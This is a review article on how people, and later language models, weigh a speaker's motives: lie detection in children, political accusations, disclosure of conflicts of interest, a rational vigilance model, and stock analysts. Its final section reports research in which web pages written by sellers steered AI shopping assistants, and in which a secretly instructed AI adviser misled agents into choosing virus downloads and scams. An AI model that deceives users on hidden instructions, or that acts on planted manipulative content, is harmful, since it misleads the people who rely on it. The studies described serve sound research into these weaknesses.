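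In some other stories the children knew the outcome, so they could check the claim. According to Mixing Memory's *Cynical from a Young Age* (2006), a psychology blog's detailed account of the experiments, all three groups believed true claims much more than false ones. Even the youngest could evidently use the scale.

In a second experiment, which added a group with an average age of 12, Mills and Keil told the children that a character's claim was wrong. The children then chose whether the character had lied, made a mistake, or been biased by what he or she wanted.

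| Average age | Claim they believed more when the outcome was unclear | Usual explanation for a false, self-serving claim |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The self-serving one | A lie |
| 8 | The one against self-interest | A lie |
| 10 | The one against self-interest | A lie |
| 12 | Not tested | A lie or bias, about equally often |

All four groups usually put a false claim against self-interest down to a mistake.

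The 6-year-olds believed Michael more when he said he had won. Jarrett explains that they naively assume someone who wants to win a race will win it. Yet children of the same age called a false claim of this kind a lie once they knew it was false, so they could use a motive to explain a lie even though they didn't use it to suspect one. Suspecting a lie is harder because the child has to imagine that Michael might have lost and then consider what he would say. The projected motive model assumes that listeners can do this, and by about age 8 they apparently can.

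The 12-year-olds also recognized that a speaker's interests can mislead the speaker as well as the audience, as Eagly's participants did with the candidate who had environmental ties. Younger children hardly ever chose bias as an explanation. Mixing Memory reports that Mills and Keil connected this to earlier findings that young children underestimate how much people interpret what they see. A child who thinks everyone at the race must have seen the same finish will almost certainly take a wrong claim to have won as a lie.

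A more recent experiment found a similar age difference with a less obvious motive. Klafka and Liszkowski (2025), in *Being honest won't pay*, told 32 five-year-olds and 32 seven-year-olds in Germany about a child who received ten cookies and gave away only one. Another child, who had given away five, then asked how many the first had donated. About half of the seven-year-olds predicted a lie, and they explained it by how the selfish child would look to others. Very few five-year-olds predicted a lie, although children of that age tell such lies in similar situations.

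Children become suspicious earlier when they themselves have something to lose. In *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020) cite evidence that children in Western cities start to mistrust rivals at around age 5. To find out whether this holds elsewhere, they tested 64 Hai||om children aged 4 to 8. The Hai||om are a people in northern Namibia who lived as hunter-gatherers until recently.

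The children played in pairs with someone they knew well. One child saw which of two balls contained candy and put a stick beside one of them as a hint. The other child then chose a ball in private. In half of the pairs, both players got candy if the guess was right. In the other half, the guesser got the candy if the guess was right and the hint-giver got it if the guess was wrong, so the hint-giver had a motive to deceive. Each child played both roles twice and learned the results only after all four rounds.

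Children ignored hints more often when the other player was a rival. But rivals seldom deceived them, and the researchers did not detect more deception from rivals than from partners who shared the reward. The researchers had expected that Hai||om norms of sharing might reduce both deception and mistrust, but the children mistrusted rivals about as much as Western children do. They understood what a rival could gain by deceiving them but overestimated how often rivals would do it. Because the results came late, the children had little chance to learn from the game how seldom rivals deceived them.

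The children who deceived others were also somewhat more likely to mistrust them, with a correlation of 0.19. Adults in the card game showed the same link.

### When a journalist accuses a politician

Michael's listeners had only one speaker's interest to consider, but a political interview usually involves two. When a journalist says that a politician is dodging a question and the politician denies it, the politician may want to protect votes, and the journalist may want a bigger audience or a reputation for toughness. Almost anyone watching can name both motives, but each speaker might say the same thing whether or not the accusation was true, so a voter can't decide whom to believe from their motives alone.

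*The power of political journalists as deception detectors* (Clementson and Xie, 2021) reports an experiment in which 209 voters judged whether a journalist had truthfully or falsely accused a politician of deception. Their judgments depended on the motive to deceive that they attributed to the journalist. This fits the projected motive model well, since the voters seem to have accepted the accusation unless they saw a reason for the journalist to make it up. It also shows that the motive that matters may be the accuser's rather than that of the person whose honesty is in question.

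The abstract of *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* adds that attributing a motive protects voters from being misled. It does so when the accusation is false, but a voter who thinks that all journalists invent scandals will reject true accusations just as readily. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because someone who already thinks an accusation is unfair may look for a reason the journalist made it.

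In a second experiment, with 259 participants, a journalist falsely accused a politician of evasion. Voters generally reacted the same way whether or not the politician refuted the charge. The exceptions were voters who found the politician's demeanor either very deceptive or hardly deceptive.

Clementson and Zhao, in *When a journalist and politician engage in deception detection*, found an even stronger reliance on demeanor. In their first study, voters couldn't tell whether a journalist's accusation was accurate and relied on the politician's demeanor. In their second, the politician honestly refuted a dishonest journalist, and voters still attended to the politician's demeanor rather than his or her words. Judges in the clock experiment also let the speaker's behavior outweigh a motive, but in that experiment the motive was the better evidence. In an interview, both the journalist and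 the politician have motives to deceive, and voters usually can't check the facts, so their reliance on demeanor is less surprising.

### Whether partisans notice different motives

Voters might also decide whose motives to suspect based on party. A Democrat might suspect the journalist of ambition when the politician is a Democrat, but suspect the politician of it when the politician is a Republican. There is good reason to expect this because truth-default theory holds that people believe members of their own group especially readily, as Clementson and Xie (2020) point out in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*. People also tend to see bias in others more easily than in themselves, as Pronin, Gilovich and Ross discuss in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*.

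Both tendencies begin early. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports that children as young as 7, about the age when they first recognize that bias is possible, rate others as more likely than themselves to act in biased ways. In *Children and Adolescents' Ingroup Biases and Developmental Differences*, adolescents were more likely than children to think that someone had spread misinformation by accident. One of the cases behind this difference involved a member of their own group when the group expected loyalty. Once people understand that someone can be honestly wrong, they can apply the idea selectively, calling their own side's false claim a mistake and the other side's a lie.

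The direct evidence from interviews is more mixed. In Clementson and Zhao's third study, party affected the results differently for Democrats and Republicans. Democrats responded more favorably when their own politician refuted the journalist, and unlike Republicans, they were not misled by demeanor. If partisanship simply made voters suspicious of anyone who challenged their side, Republicans should also have responded more favorably when their politician refuted the journalist. Perhaps many Republicans already distrusted the journalist, so a refutation added little, but this is a guess.

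A difference in how voters react to a refutation also doesn't show whose motive they had noticed. Researchers could find out by showing everyone the same interview, changing only the politician's party, and asking people what each speaker stood to gain before they give a verdict. If Democrats and Republicans listed the same motives but reached opposite verdicts, party loyalty would be affecting how much weight they gave a motive, not whether they noticed it.

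### How much people overestimate self-interest

Partisans may be wrong about whose interest matters, and people more generally misjudge how much self-interest matters. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) demonstrated this in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*. In one study, they asked students whether they would give blood, either for $15 or for nothing, and what share of other students would agree to do so.

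| | For nothing | For $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who said they would give blood | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
| Students' estimate for others | 33% | 62% | 29 points |

The students thought that money would nearly double the number of donors, overestimating its effect almost threefold. Most of the error came from underestimating how many of their peers would give blood for free. They guessed a third, but nearly two thirds said they would.

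Saying that one would give blood is easy, and some of the students may have wanted to seem generous, which would make money look less important than it is. But payment also did not have the effect one might expect in a Swedish experiment in which people decided whether to give blood. According to a summary by Zviran, an Israeli pay consultancy, 52% of women decided to give blood when it was voluntary, but only 30% did when they were offered about $7. When they could give the money to a children's cancer charity, the figure was 53%. Payment had no significant effect on 119 men. Someone who assumed that money would attract donors would have been wrong about even the direction of its effect on the women.

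These results concern giving blood rather than lying, so they don't show how much people overestimate lying for gain. The Hai||om children's game is closer to lying for gain, and mistrust in it clearly exceeded deception. In the die and coin experiments, people also pass up much of what they could gain by lying. Together, these findings make it likely that listeners who see a motive often exaggerate how strongly it affects what the speaker says.

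Overestimating the influence of self-interest should make listeners too trusting of speakers who argue against their own interest, as well as too suspicious of those who argue for it. If self-interest were nearly irresistible, only overwhelming facts could make a criminal call for stronger courts. If its influence is fairly weak, many criminals may hold that view for ordinary reasons, such as having been victims themselves, so a criminal's call for stronger courts is weaker evidence that they are needed.

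### When suspicion is worth its cost

A listener can overestimate self-interest and still be right to be careful, because being deceived may cost much more than doubting an honest speaker. Doubt pays on average if:

chance of a lie × cost of being deceived > chance of honesty × cost of doubting an honest speaker

Suppose a buyer who believes a lie about a used car will pay $4,000 for repairs, while one who walks away from a sound car loses $200 worth of time finding another. Walking away is then the better choice if the chance of a lie is above 200 / (200 + 4,000), or about 5%. The buyer is therefore right to be suspicious even if nine in ten salesmen tell the truth.

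If the true chance of a lie is 10% and the buyer thinks it is 30%, the mistake is harmless, because either figure justifies walking away. But if the car is an unusually good offer and giving it up would cost $1,000, the threshold for walking away rises to 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20%, and the same mistake makes the buyer give up a car that was worth the risk. In the Hai||om children's game, a guesser lost one piece of candy for a wrong guess, whether it came from trusting a false hint or rejecting a true one. Mistrust would have helped only if more than half of the hints were false, so the children lost candy by it.

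*Epistemology for Beginners* offers a related explanation for why children grow warier of deception at around age 5. They begin to spend more time with other children, who are more likely than their caregivers to deceive them in harmful ways, so on this view the trust that was sensible at home becomes riskier. The argument concerns how often harmful lies occur, but how much harm each one does matters in the same way.

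This is a better reason for caution than for disbelief. The buyer who walks away over a 10% risk has no reason to think the salesman is probably lying, and would be wrong to tell the neighbors he is a crook. The buyer would often do better to get an inspection, which protects against a lie without treating an honest salesman as a liar.

Wrongly doubting a speaker isn't always less harmful than wrongly believing one, either. In Eagly's town, a resident who dismisses the candidate's warning because the candidate is courting environmentalists avoids being fooled by a politician, but the town may lose its river if the warning is true.

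## Advisers who earn a commission

A buyer who learns that a salesman earns a commission can give his advice less weight without ignoring it. How much less should depend on how large the commission is and how much the salesman cares about the buyer. Psychologists call this motivational vigilance, which means adjusting how far one believes a speaker according to his incentives and his benevolence, or how much weight he gives the listener's interests against his own.

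In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) worked out how an ideal listener would make this adjustment. They developed the model further and tested it on more than a thousand people in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025).

### How an ideal listener would treat advice

The model begins with what the adviser wants, which is a mixture of the listener's reward and his own:

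joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

R(a) = λRₗ(a) + (1 − λ)Rₛ(a)

Here *a* is something the listener might do, such as buying the car, and λ (lambda) is the adviser's benevolence. An adviser with a λ of 1 cares only about the listener, and one with a λ of 0 cares only about himself.

The second equation describes what the adviser will say. He tends to choose the statement that he expects to bring the highest joint reward:

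chance of a statement ∝ exp(β × joint reward expected from it)

P(u | Rₗ, Rₛ, λ) ∝ exp[β × Σ R(a) × π(a | u)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to." The expected reward of a statement *u* is the average joint reward of the possible actions, weighted by the probability π that a listener who takes advice at face value will respond to *u* with each action. The number β (beta) measures how consistently the adviser picks the best statement, and if β is 0, he picks one at random.

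In the third equation, the listener reasons backward from the advice to what the product is worth:

belief about the product after the advice ∝ chance that this adviser would say this × earlier beliefs

P(Rₗ | u) ∝ P(u | Rₗ, Rₛ, λ) × P(Rₗ) × P(Rₛ) × P(λ)

The earlier beliefs are about the product, the adviser's reward and the adviser's benevolence. This is Bayes' rule, which Street and colleagues also used to combine behavior and context.

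For example, suppose that a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to the listener, and that the alternative is worth 0.5. The adviser knows the product's worth, earns a commission only on the product, and expects the listener to follow his advice. Let β be 5. With no commission, a rather selfish adviser (λ = 0.2) values a good product at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the alternative at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Multiplying the difference of 0.1 by β gives 0.5, so he recommends the good product with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

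| Adviser | Commission | Recommends a good product | Recommends a bad product | Chance that a recommended product is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | None | 62% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | 1 | 99% | 97% | 0.50 |
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8) | None | 88% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8) | 1 | 95% | 27% | 0.78 |

With a commission, the selfish adviser recommends the product almost every time, whether it is good or bad, so after hearing his recommendation the listener still puts the chance that the product is good at 50%. The commission is a sufficient reason for him to recommend the product, so the listener no longer needs its quality to explain the recommendation. Students who read that a criminal wanted weaker courts could reason in the same way. The benevolent adviser's recommendation loses only about a quarter of its value, since it still raises the chance that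 the product is good by 28 points instead of 38.

In this example, even a greedy adviser's recommendation never lowers the chance below 50%. Like a denial in the trivia game, it can be worthless without being evidence of the opposite. Yet when 77 people judged a credit card in Oktar and colleagues' first experiment, ratings fell below neutral when a stranger recommended it. This could be plain hostility to people on commission, but someone who suspects that the company recovers the cost of a large bonus from cardholders also has good reason to treat the bonus as a bad sign.

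Unlike the projected motive model, this one doesn't imply that listeners should trust every adviser who has nothing to gain. In the example, a selfish adviser without a commission gets only to 62%, because he barely cares what the listener buys and so often recommends carelessly. The equations don't include a preference for telling the truth, but Levine, Kim and Hamel found that people are honest nearly every time the truth suits them, which suggests that most people have one. Still, someone can honestly recommend a product without thinking much about it, and a listener would be right to put little weight on such a recommendation.

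### Friends, strangers and referral bonuses

For the first of the two larger experiments, the researchers recruited 626 American adults online. Each considered advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, an adviser who claimed to have done a lot of research told the participant to get a certain card and gave them a sign-up link. The adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than others. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus would be.

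People believed advisers more if they thought them benevolent and less if the bonus was large, and a bonus lowered belief less when they thought the adviser benevolent. The preprint gives the effect of incentives on participants' beliefs as +0.27, but the plus sign is evidently a misprint, since incentives lowered belief according to the text and the corresponding effect in the model is −0.27.

The average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at .96 for the card, .94 for the house and .99 for the medicine. Individuals' ratings fit the predictions less closely, with a median correlation of .74.

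But a much simpler rule fitted the ratings slightly better than the full model did. It subtracts the attractiveness of the bonus from the adviser's benevolence, with no reasoning about what the adviser would have said otherwise. The full model was better at predicting how the effect of a bonus would shrink as the adviser became more benevolent, since a friend is less likely than a stranger to mislead someone for $10. Still, the first experiment couldn't show whether people reason about motives or just mark advice down whenever the adviser gains from it.

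### When the listener shares the gain

The second experiment separated these possibilities by aligning the adviser's interests with the listener's. The adviser and the new cardholder now split the referral bonus equally. The houses with high commissions were those that had to sell quickly, at a steep discount. Drug companies paid doctors according to how well their earlier patients had done. A person who trusts advice less whenever the adviser gains from it should still have been more suspicious when the payment was larger.

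The 555 participants instead rated the recommended option higher as the adviser's payment rose. The full model's predictions again matched the average ratings, with a correlation of .96 in all three scenarios. The simple rule's predictions now correlated negatively with the ratings, at −.59 for the card, −.21 for the house and −.49 for the medicine. Adding the bonus instead of subtracting it could make the rule fit these ratings, but no single version fits both experiments. To know which version to use, people would need some understanding of how the adviser's interests relate to their own.

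The projected motive model is consistent with this result, since an adviser who earns more when the listener earns more has nothing to gain by misleading the listener. The result counts only against the cruder idea that any gain to the adviser should arouse suspicion.

It is less clear that participants trusted the advisers more. To represent shared interests, the researchers let the adviser's reward predict the listener's:

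chance that the product is good = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × adviser's reward

Here ρ (rho) runs from 0, for unrelated interests, to 1, for identical ones. (A different version covers opposed interests.) If ρ is 0.5, a product that pays the adviser 1 has a 75% chance of being good before he gives any advice, and one that pays him nothing has a 25% chance. In the earlier example, after the selfish adviser's recommendation, the listener would then put the chance that the product is good at 75% with the commission and 35% without it. The commission makes the product look much better, but his advice adds almost nothing to what the listener can already infer from the commission. A participant who learned that half of a $1,000 bonus was theirs could likewise prefer the card without trusting whoever recommended it.

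One result from the credit card scenario does point to trust. A larger shared bonus raised ratings more when the adviser was close to the participant. The researchers suggest that people thought a friend or partner would be less likely than a stranger to lie about how the bonus worked. If so, participants still considered who was telling them that their interests were shared.

The researchers explained the shared interests to participants beforehand and excluded 83 people who still did not understand them. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such information once they understand it, but it does not measure how often they would notice it on their own. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) have since given the same kind of test to language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants.

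The two experiments also can't show that people discount advice enough. A correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall with the model's predictions, so it would be just as high if every participant had reacted half as strongly as they should. The researchers also fitted three of the model's settings, including how consistent advisers are, to the participants' own answers, so the model could partly adjust to whatever level of suspicion people showed. Testing whether listeners are suspicious enough requires advice that somebody actually gave for money, about something with a known value.

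### Advice from a rival

Researchers can check whether suspicion is justified by using a game in which people actually advise each other. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of people answer the same questions online. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or the answer the first player had actually given, which the researchers called spying. The payoffs rewarded cooperation, competition, or neither.

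Advice was least honest when the players were competing, which was also when information from the first player influenced the second player least, so the second players' caution was in the right direction. When they could choose, they preferred spying on the first player's answer to getting advice, which makes sense because the first player had a reason to distort the advice but not their own answer. But whatever the payoffs, advice had more influence than spying when players could choose between them, and less when they could not. Perhaps those who asked for advice were already inclined to trust it.

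### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Advisers outside such games often have to say what they stand to gain. Disclosure is a standard remedy for conflicts of interest among doctors, auditors and stock analysts, and it makes a hidden motive apparent. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive the advice. Daylian Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail.

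The 147 students were either advisers or estimators. The estimators estimated the money in each of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate answer. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the answer was above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of the two groups with this conflict, the estimator learned of it from a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

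| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's private estimate | Advice | Estimator's answer | Estimator's average error | Estimator's earnings per jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High answers, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High answers, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to inflate their advice by another $4. Estimators did not fully follow the advice, but they still made larger errors and earned less than estimators who had received no warning. The difference in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

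Cain acknowledges that inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, because the jars held $18.16 on average and people tended to guess too low. An estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could therefore move away from the right answer. The average answer in the last row is almost exactly correct because errors in opposite directions canceled out, but the individual answers in that row were the least accurate of any row.

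A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem. Estimators now guessed the sale prices of four houses near the university in Pittsburgh. They had a photograph, a map and a list of features, and their advisers also had the tax assessment and the prices of similar houses. Each pair stayed together for all four houses, so an adviser could lose an estimator's trust. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest copied out by hand a statement that their pay depended on how high the estimate was relative to the sale price.

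| Adviser's incentive | Advice | Estimator's answer | Estimator's earnings per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers, not disclosed | $204,331 | $202,529 | $1.86 |
| Accurate answers, disclosed | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
| High answers, not disclosed | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| High answers, disclosed | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

The four houses had sold for about $190,400 on average. Conflicted advisers who disclosed nothing therefore overstated the price by roughly $46,000, and estimators took off about a third of that. Advisers who disclosed their conflict overstated it by $65,000, and estimators took off about 40% of that. Disclosure clearly made estimators more suspicious, as the projected motive model predicts, but not nearly suspicious enough, and their earnings fell by more than a third.

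These estimators had only a written number and a written warning. They could not see or hear the adviser, so an honest face or a confident voice can't explain why they believed too much. Unlike the judges in the clock experiment, they had no behavior to distract them from the adviser's incentive, but they still gave it too little weight.

Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it further to compensate, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Or disclosing may have eased their consciences, because they felt that estimators who knew about the conflict could look after themselves, which the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms further.

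The rational model does not account for strategic exaggeration. Its listener is suspicious, but its adviser assumes that the listener will take advice at face value. An adviser who has disclosed a commission knows that the listener is aware of it, and may exaggerate more to compensate. A listener who corrects only for the exaggeration aimed at a naive audience will then correct too little, even if their reasoning is sound.

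Other experiments have found disclosure less harmful. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, examined whether the threat of punishment can restrain advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in laboratories because experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company usually believes in the drug. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, so the reply deserves some caution, but it identifies a real difference between experiments and practice. A patient who decides that the doctor is sincere may see no need to discount the advice.

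### Following advice without trusting it

People may also give in to advice they doubt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, asked 112 people to imagine being a patient and played them a recording of a doctor who recommended joining a clinical trial. Half of them heard the doctor add that he would receive a fee for the referral. These listeners trusted him less than the others did (3.68 against 4.02 on a five-point scale), but they worried more that refusing would make him think they considered him biased (3.13 against 2.41). The two groups were about equally willing to join the trial, perhaps because the lower trust and the greater pressure offset each other.

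A patient can turn down a trial for many reasons, such as being happy with the current drug, but after the doctor discloses a conflict of interest, a refusal looks like an accusation. The researchers found the same worry whether the doctor disclosed voluntarily or by law, and whether the conflict was large or small. It lessened when the information came from someone else, such as a receptionist handing over a sheet of paper. They distinguish it from a panhandler effect, in which the disclosure sounds like a request for a favor, as when a customer learns that the salesman needs one more sale to keep his job.

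This matters for any study that infers belief from behavior. A patient who follows a doctor's advice after hearing about the fee may believe the doctor is honest, or may just want to avoid an unpleasant moment.

Real patients seem to react even less than people who imagine being patients. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied 1,903 patients at a large American hospital. Each patient's doctor had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year, but only some patients learned of these payments from their appointment reminder letters. The disclosure did not change how many patients missed or canceled their appointments. Among the 867 who attended and answered a survey, those who had received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's payments but trusted the doctor just as much.

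The letters told patients that their doctor received money, but not that the doctor would earn more by prescribing one treatment rather than another. Patients who couldn't connect the money to any particular advice may not have seen a motive to deceive, so the result doesn't necessarily show a failure of vigilance. The survey also came after the appointment, so patients could judge the doctor by their conversation as well as by the letter.

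Disclosure can also cause the opposite mistake. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 people, on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. People thought worse of these advisers' character, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. An honest adviser who earns a commission is therefore in much the same position as Ms. K. with her grudge, except that a full account of the facts did not clear the adviser.

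### Small investors and stock analysts

Investors regularly face advisers with conflicts of interest, and stock exchanges record the investors' trades. Analysts at brokerage firms publish recommendations that run from "strong sell" to "strong buy." They have several reasons to be too positive. A "buy" can bring in orders from any investor, while a "sell" mostly concerns people who already own the stock. Companies may stop talking to analysts who criticize them. If the analyst's bank is also helping a company sell new shares, the company expects support. According to Cain's dissertation, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron rated it "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

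In *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) examined how investors on the New York Stock Exchange responded to such recommendations. Fewer than 5% of the recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell." Affiliated analysts, whose bank had a recent business tie to the company, were even more positive. The researchers treated trades under $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades over $50,000 as coming from institutions such as pension funds, then measured whether buying or selling was unusually strong around the day of a recommendation. An earlier version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004), explains the method in full.

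| Recommendation by an unaffiliated analyst | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders treated every recommendation as one step less favorable than stated, which is roughly the right adjustment for the analysts' incentives. Small traders followed the recommendations literally. Large traders also reacted less to a "buy" or "strong buy" when the analyst was affiliated, while small traders reacted the same way whether or not the analyst was affiliated.

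A portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' recommendations literally fell 17.8% behind the market over a year, and one that did the same with unaffiliated analysts' recommendations fell 4.5% behind.

Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, because finding out takes time. Malmendier and Shanthikumar reply that investors could see without knowing this that analysts in general hardly ever say "sell." They add that brokerages which never handle new share issues are easier to identify and gave the least inflated advice, yet small investors showed no special interest in them. Their argument is persuasive about investors who read recommendations regularly, but someone who buys a stock twice a year after reading one report may never have seen enough recommendations to notice the pattern.

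The projected motive model predicts that an investor like that would trust the analyst. An analyst's incentive is much harder to see than a salesman's commission, because it comes from the bank's dealings with a third party rather than from the investor's purchase. By contrast, the estimators in the house experiment could read about the incentive in the adviser's handwriting. So some people lose money because they don't see the motive, while others see it and still correct too little, and disclosure can help only the first group.

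### Why people discount better on paper

Listeners look almost ideally rational in the referral-bonus experiments and gullible in the experiments with real money, partly because the tasks differ. Participants who rated the credit card saw the same advice with four different bonuses, so it was obvious that they should respond to the bonus, and they only had to move their rating in the right direction. Each estimator in the house experiment met one adviser with one incentive and had to decide how many thousands of dollars to subtract. To do that well, the estimator needed to know how much such advisers exaggerate for a few dollars, and the disclosure didn't include that information.

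The number itself also has an effect, because people's estimates tend to move toward any figure they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, some that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and others that it was random or that its source might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference. A recommended credit card doesn't come with a suggested figure, so this effect doesn't apply to people judging one.

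Vignettes also leave out advisers who respond to being doubted and doctors whose feelings a patient might hurt. A recommendation is also a simple kind of message. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues consider speakers who mislead by choosing which truths to tell, such as an investigator with drug company funding who reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. A listener who checks that statement will find it correct. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions, and found limits to how well people reason about informants who mislead deliberately.

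Cain points out that most people picture a conflict of interest as a corrupt expert knowingly giving bad advice, while much of the research finds that experts come to believe what it pays them to believe. The coin experiment contains a hint of this. Advisers who earned more for high answers also gave slightly higher private estimates, even though they earned money for getting those right, but the difference could be due to chance. A patient who correctly decides that a doctor wouldn't lie for a fee can therefore still get biased advice, because the doctor may sincerely believe it.

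Experience could teach people how much to discount, and institutional investors may have learned this way. In the coin and house experiments, participants were told the true values in the later rounds. This did not detectably help estimators, but there were only two or three such rounds. Outside the laboratory, the feedback mostly reaches advisers. A real estate agent sees what dozens of houses sell for and how buyers respond to each claim, while most buyers never find out what became of the houses they rejected.

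## Language models as judges of a speaker's motive

Some buyers now have a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, read the seller's page, the reviews and the sponsored videos and recommend a product. An AI agent is a language model that also acts, for example by following links, placing orders or changing computer code. Many of the people who write what a language model reads benefit if it accepts their claims, so its user depends on it to take their motives into account.

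Sellers can exploit a system that is too trusting. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers used such pages, the assistants recommended all of the products less often. Shopping agents do react to some signs of who is behind a promotion. Allouah and colleagues, cited in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), found that these agents respond differently to a "sponsored" label than to an endorsement from the shopping platform.

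### Commissions and sponsored videos

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models the credit card, house and medicine scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had given people. Newer models have since replaced these ten. Each model rated the recommended option for all 16 combinations of adviser and payment. The ratings of Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 to 0.94, and with the predictions of the rational model of an ideal listener at 0.79 to 0.91.

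Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, agreed less with people: 0.86 for o1, 0.71 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 followed the rational model well when it judged the advice for itself (0.79) but not when it helped a user judge the advice (−0.14), which assistants do more often.

Reasoning also made models easier to influence in a game that Wu and colleagues adapted from Watson and Morgan. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained, then saw either another player's advice or the answer that player had given. Like people, both models moved further toward the answer than toward the advice, and were influenced less by a competitor than by a partner. But when the models reasoned in writing first, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player in three of four cases, while people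 moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward an answer.

The commission scenarios make the motive obvious, because they state the payment in dollars and each model received all 16 versions in one conversation. For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal, each in a separate conversation. The quality ratings now barely followed the rational model, with correlations that averaged 0.06 and stayed below 0.2 for all 12 combinations of language model and prompt.

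The researchers then added a sentence asking the language model to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives." The correlation rose in all 12 combinations, significantly in eight, and averaged 0.18. GPT-4o's rose the most, from −0.01 to 0.31. Even so, a correlation of 0.18 means the rational model's predictions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings.

These low correlations probably understate how much the models allowed for the speakers' incentives. Every channel had a sponsor, so incentives varied less than in scenarios where bonuses ranged from nothing to $1,000. A model that lowered its ratings of all 300 products equally because of the sponsorship would still have had a correlation of about zero. Wu and colleagues also had no human ratings of the videos for comparison. The improvement from one added sentence is better evidence of a problem, since it suggests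 that the models could take the incentive into account but often didn't without a reminder.

Wu and colleagues suggest that other details distracted the language models, because the ratings fitted the rational model better for short transcripts than for long ones. But six of the 24 correlations in that comparison are zero apart from rounding error. Real ratings are unlikely to produce so many zeros, so the calculation may be wrong.

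### Agents with a malicious adviser

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice could make agents take harmful actions. The agents were six more recent models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5 played the adviser. It had the right answer, along with secret instructions to either help or mislead the agent. The agent was told only that the suggestion came from an outside adviser.

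| Task | What the agent had to do | Number of tasks | Change in success with malicious advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | Find a safe game download among real websites, some with viruses | 4 | −50.0 points |
| Online shopping | Choose the best of four real listings, one of them a scam | 10 | −46.1 points |
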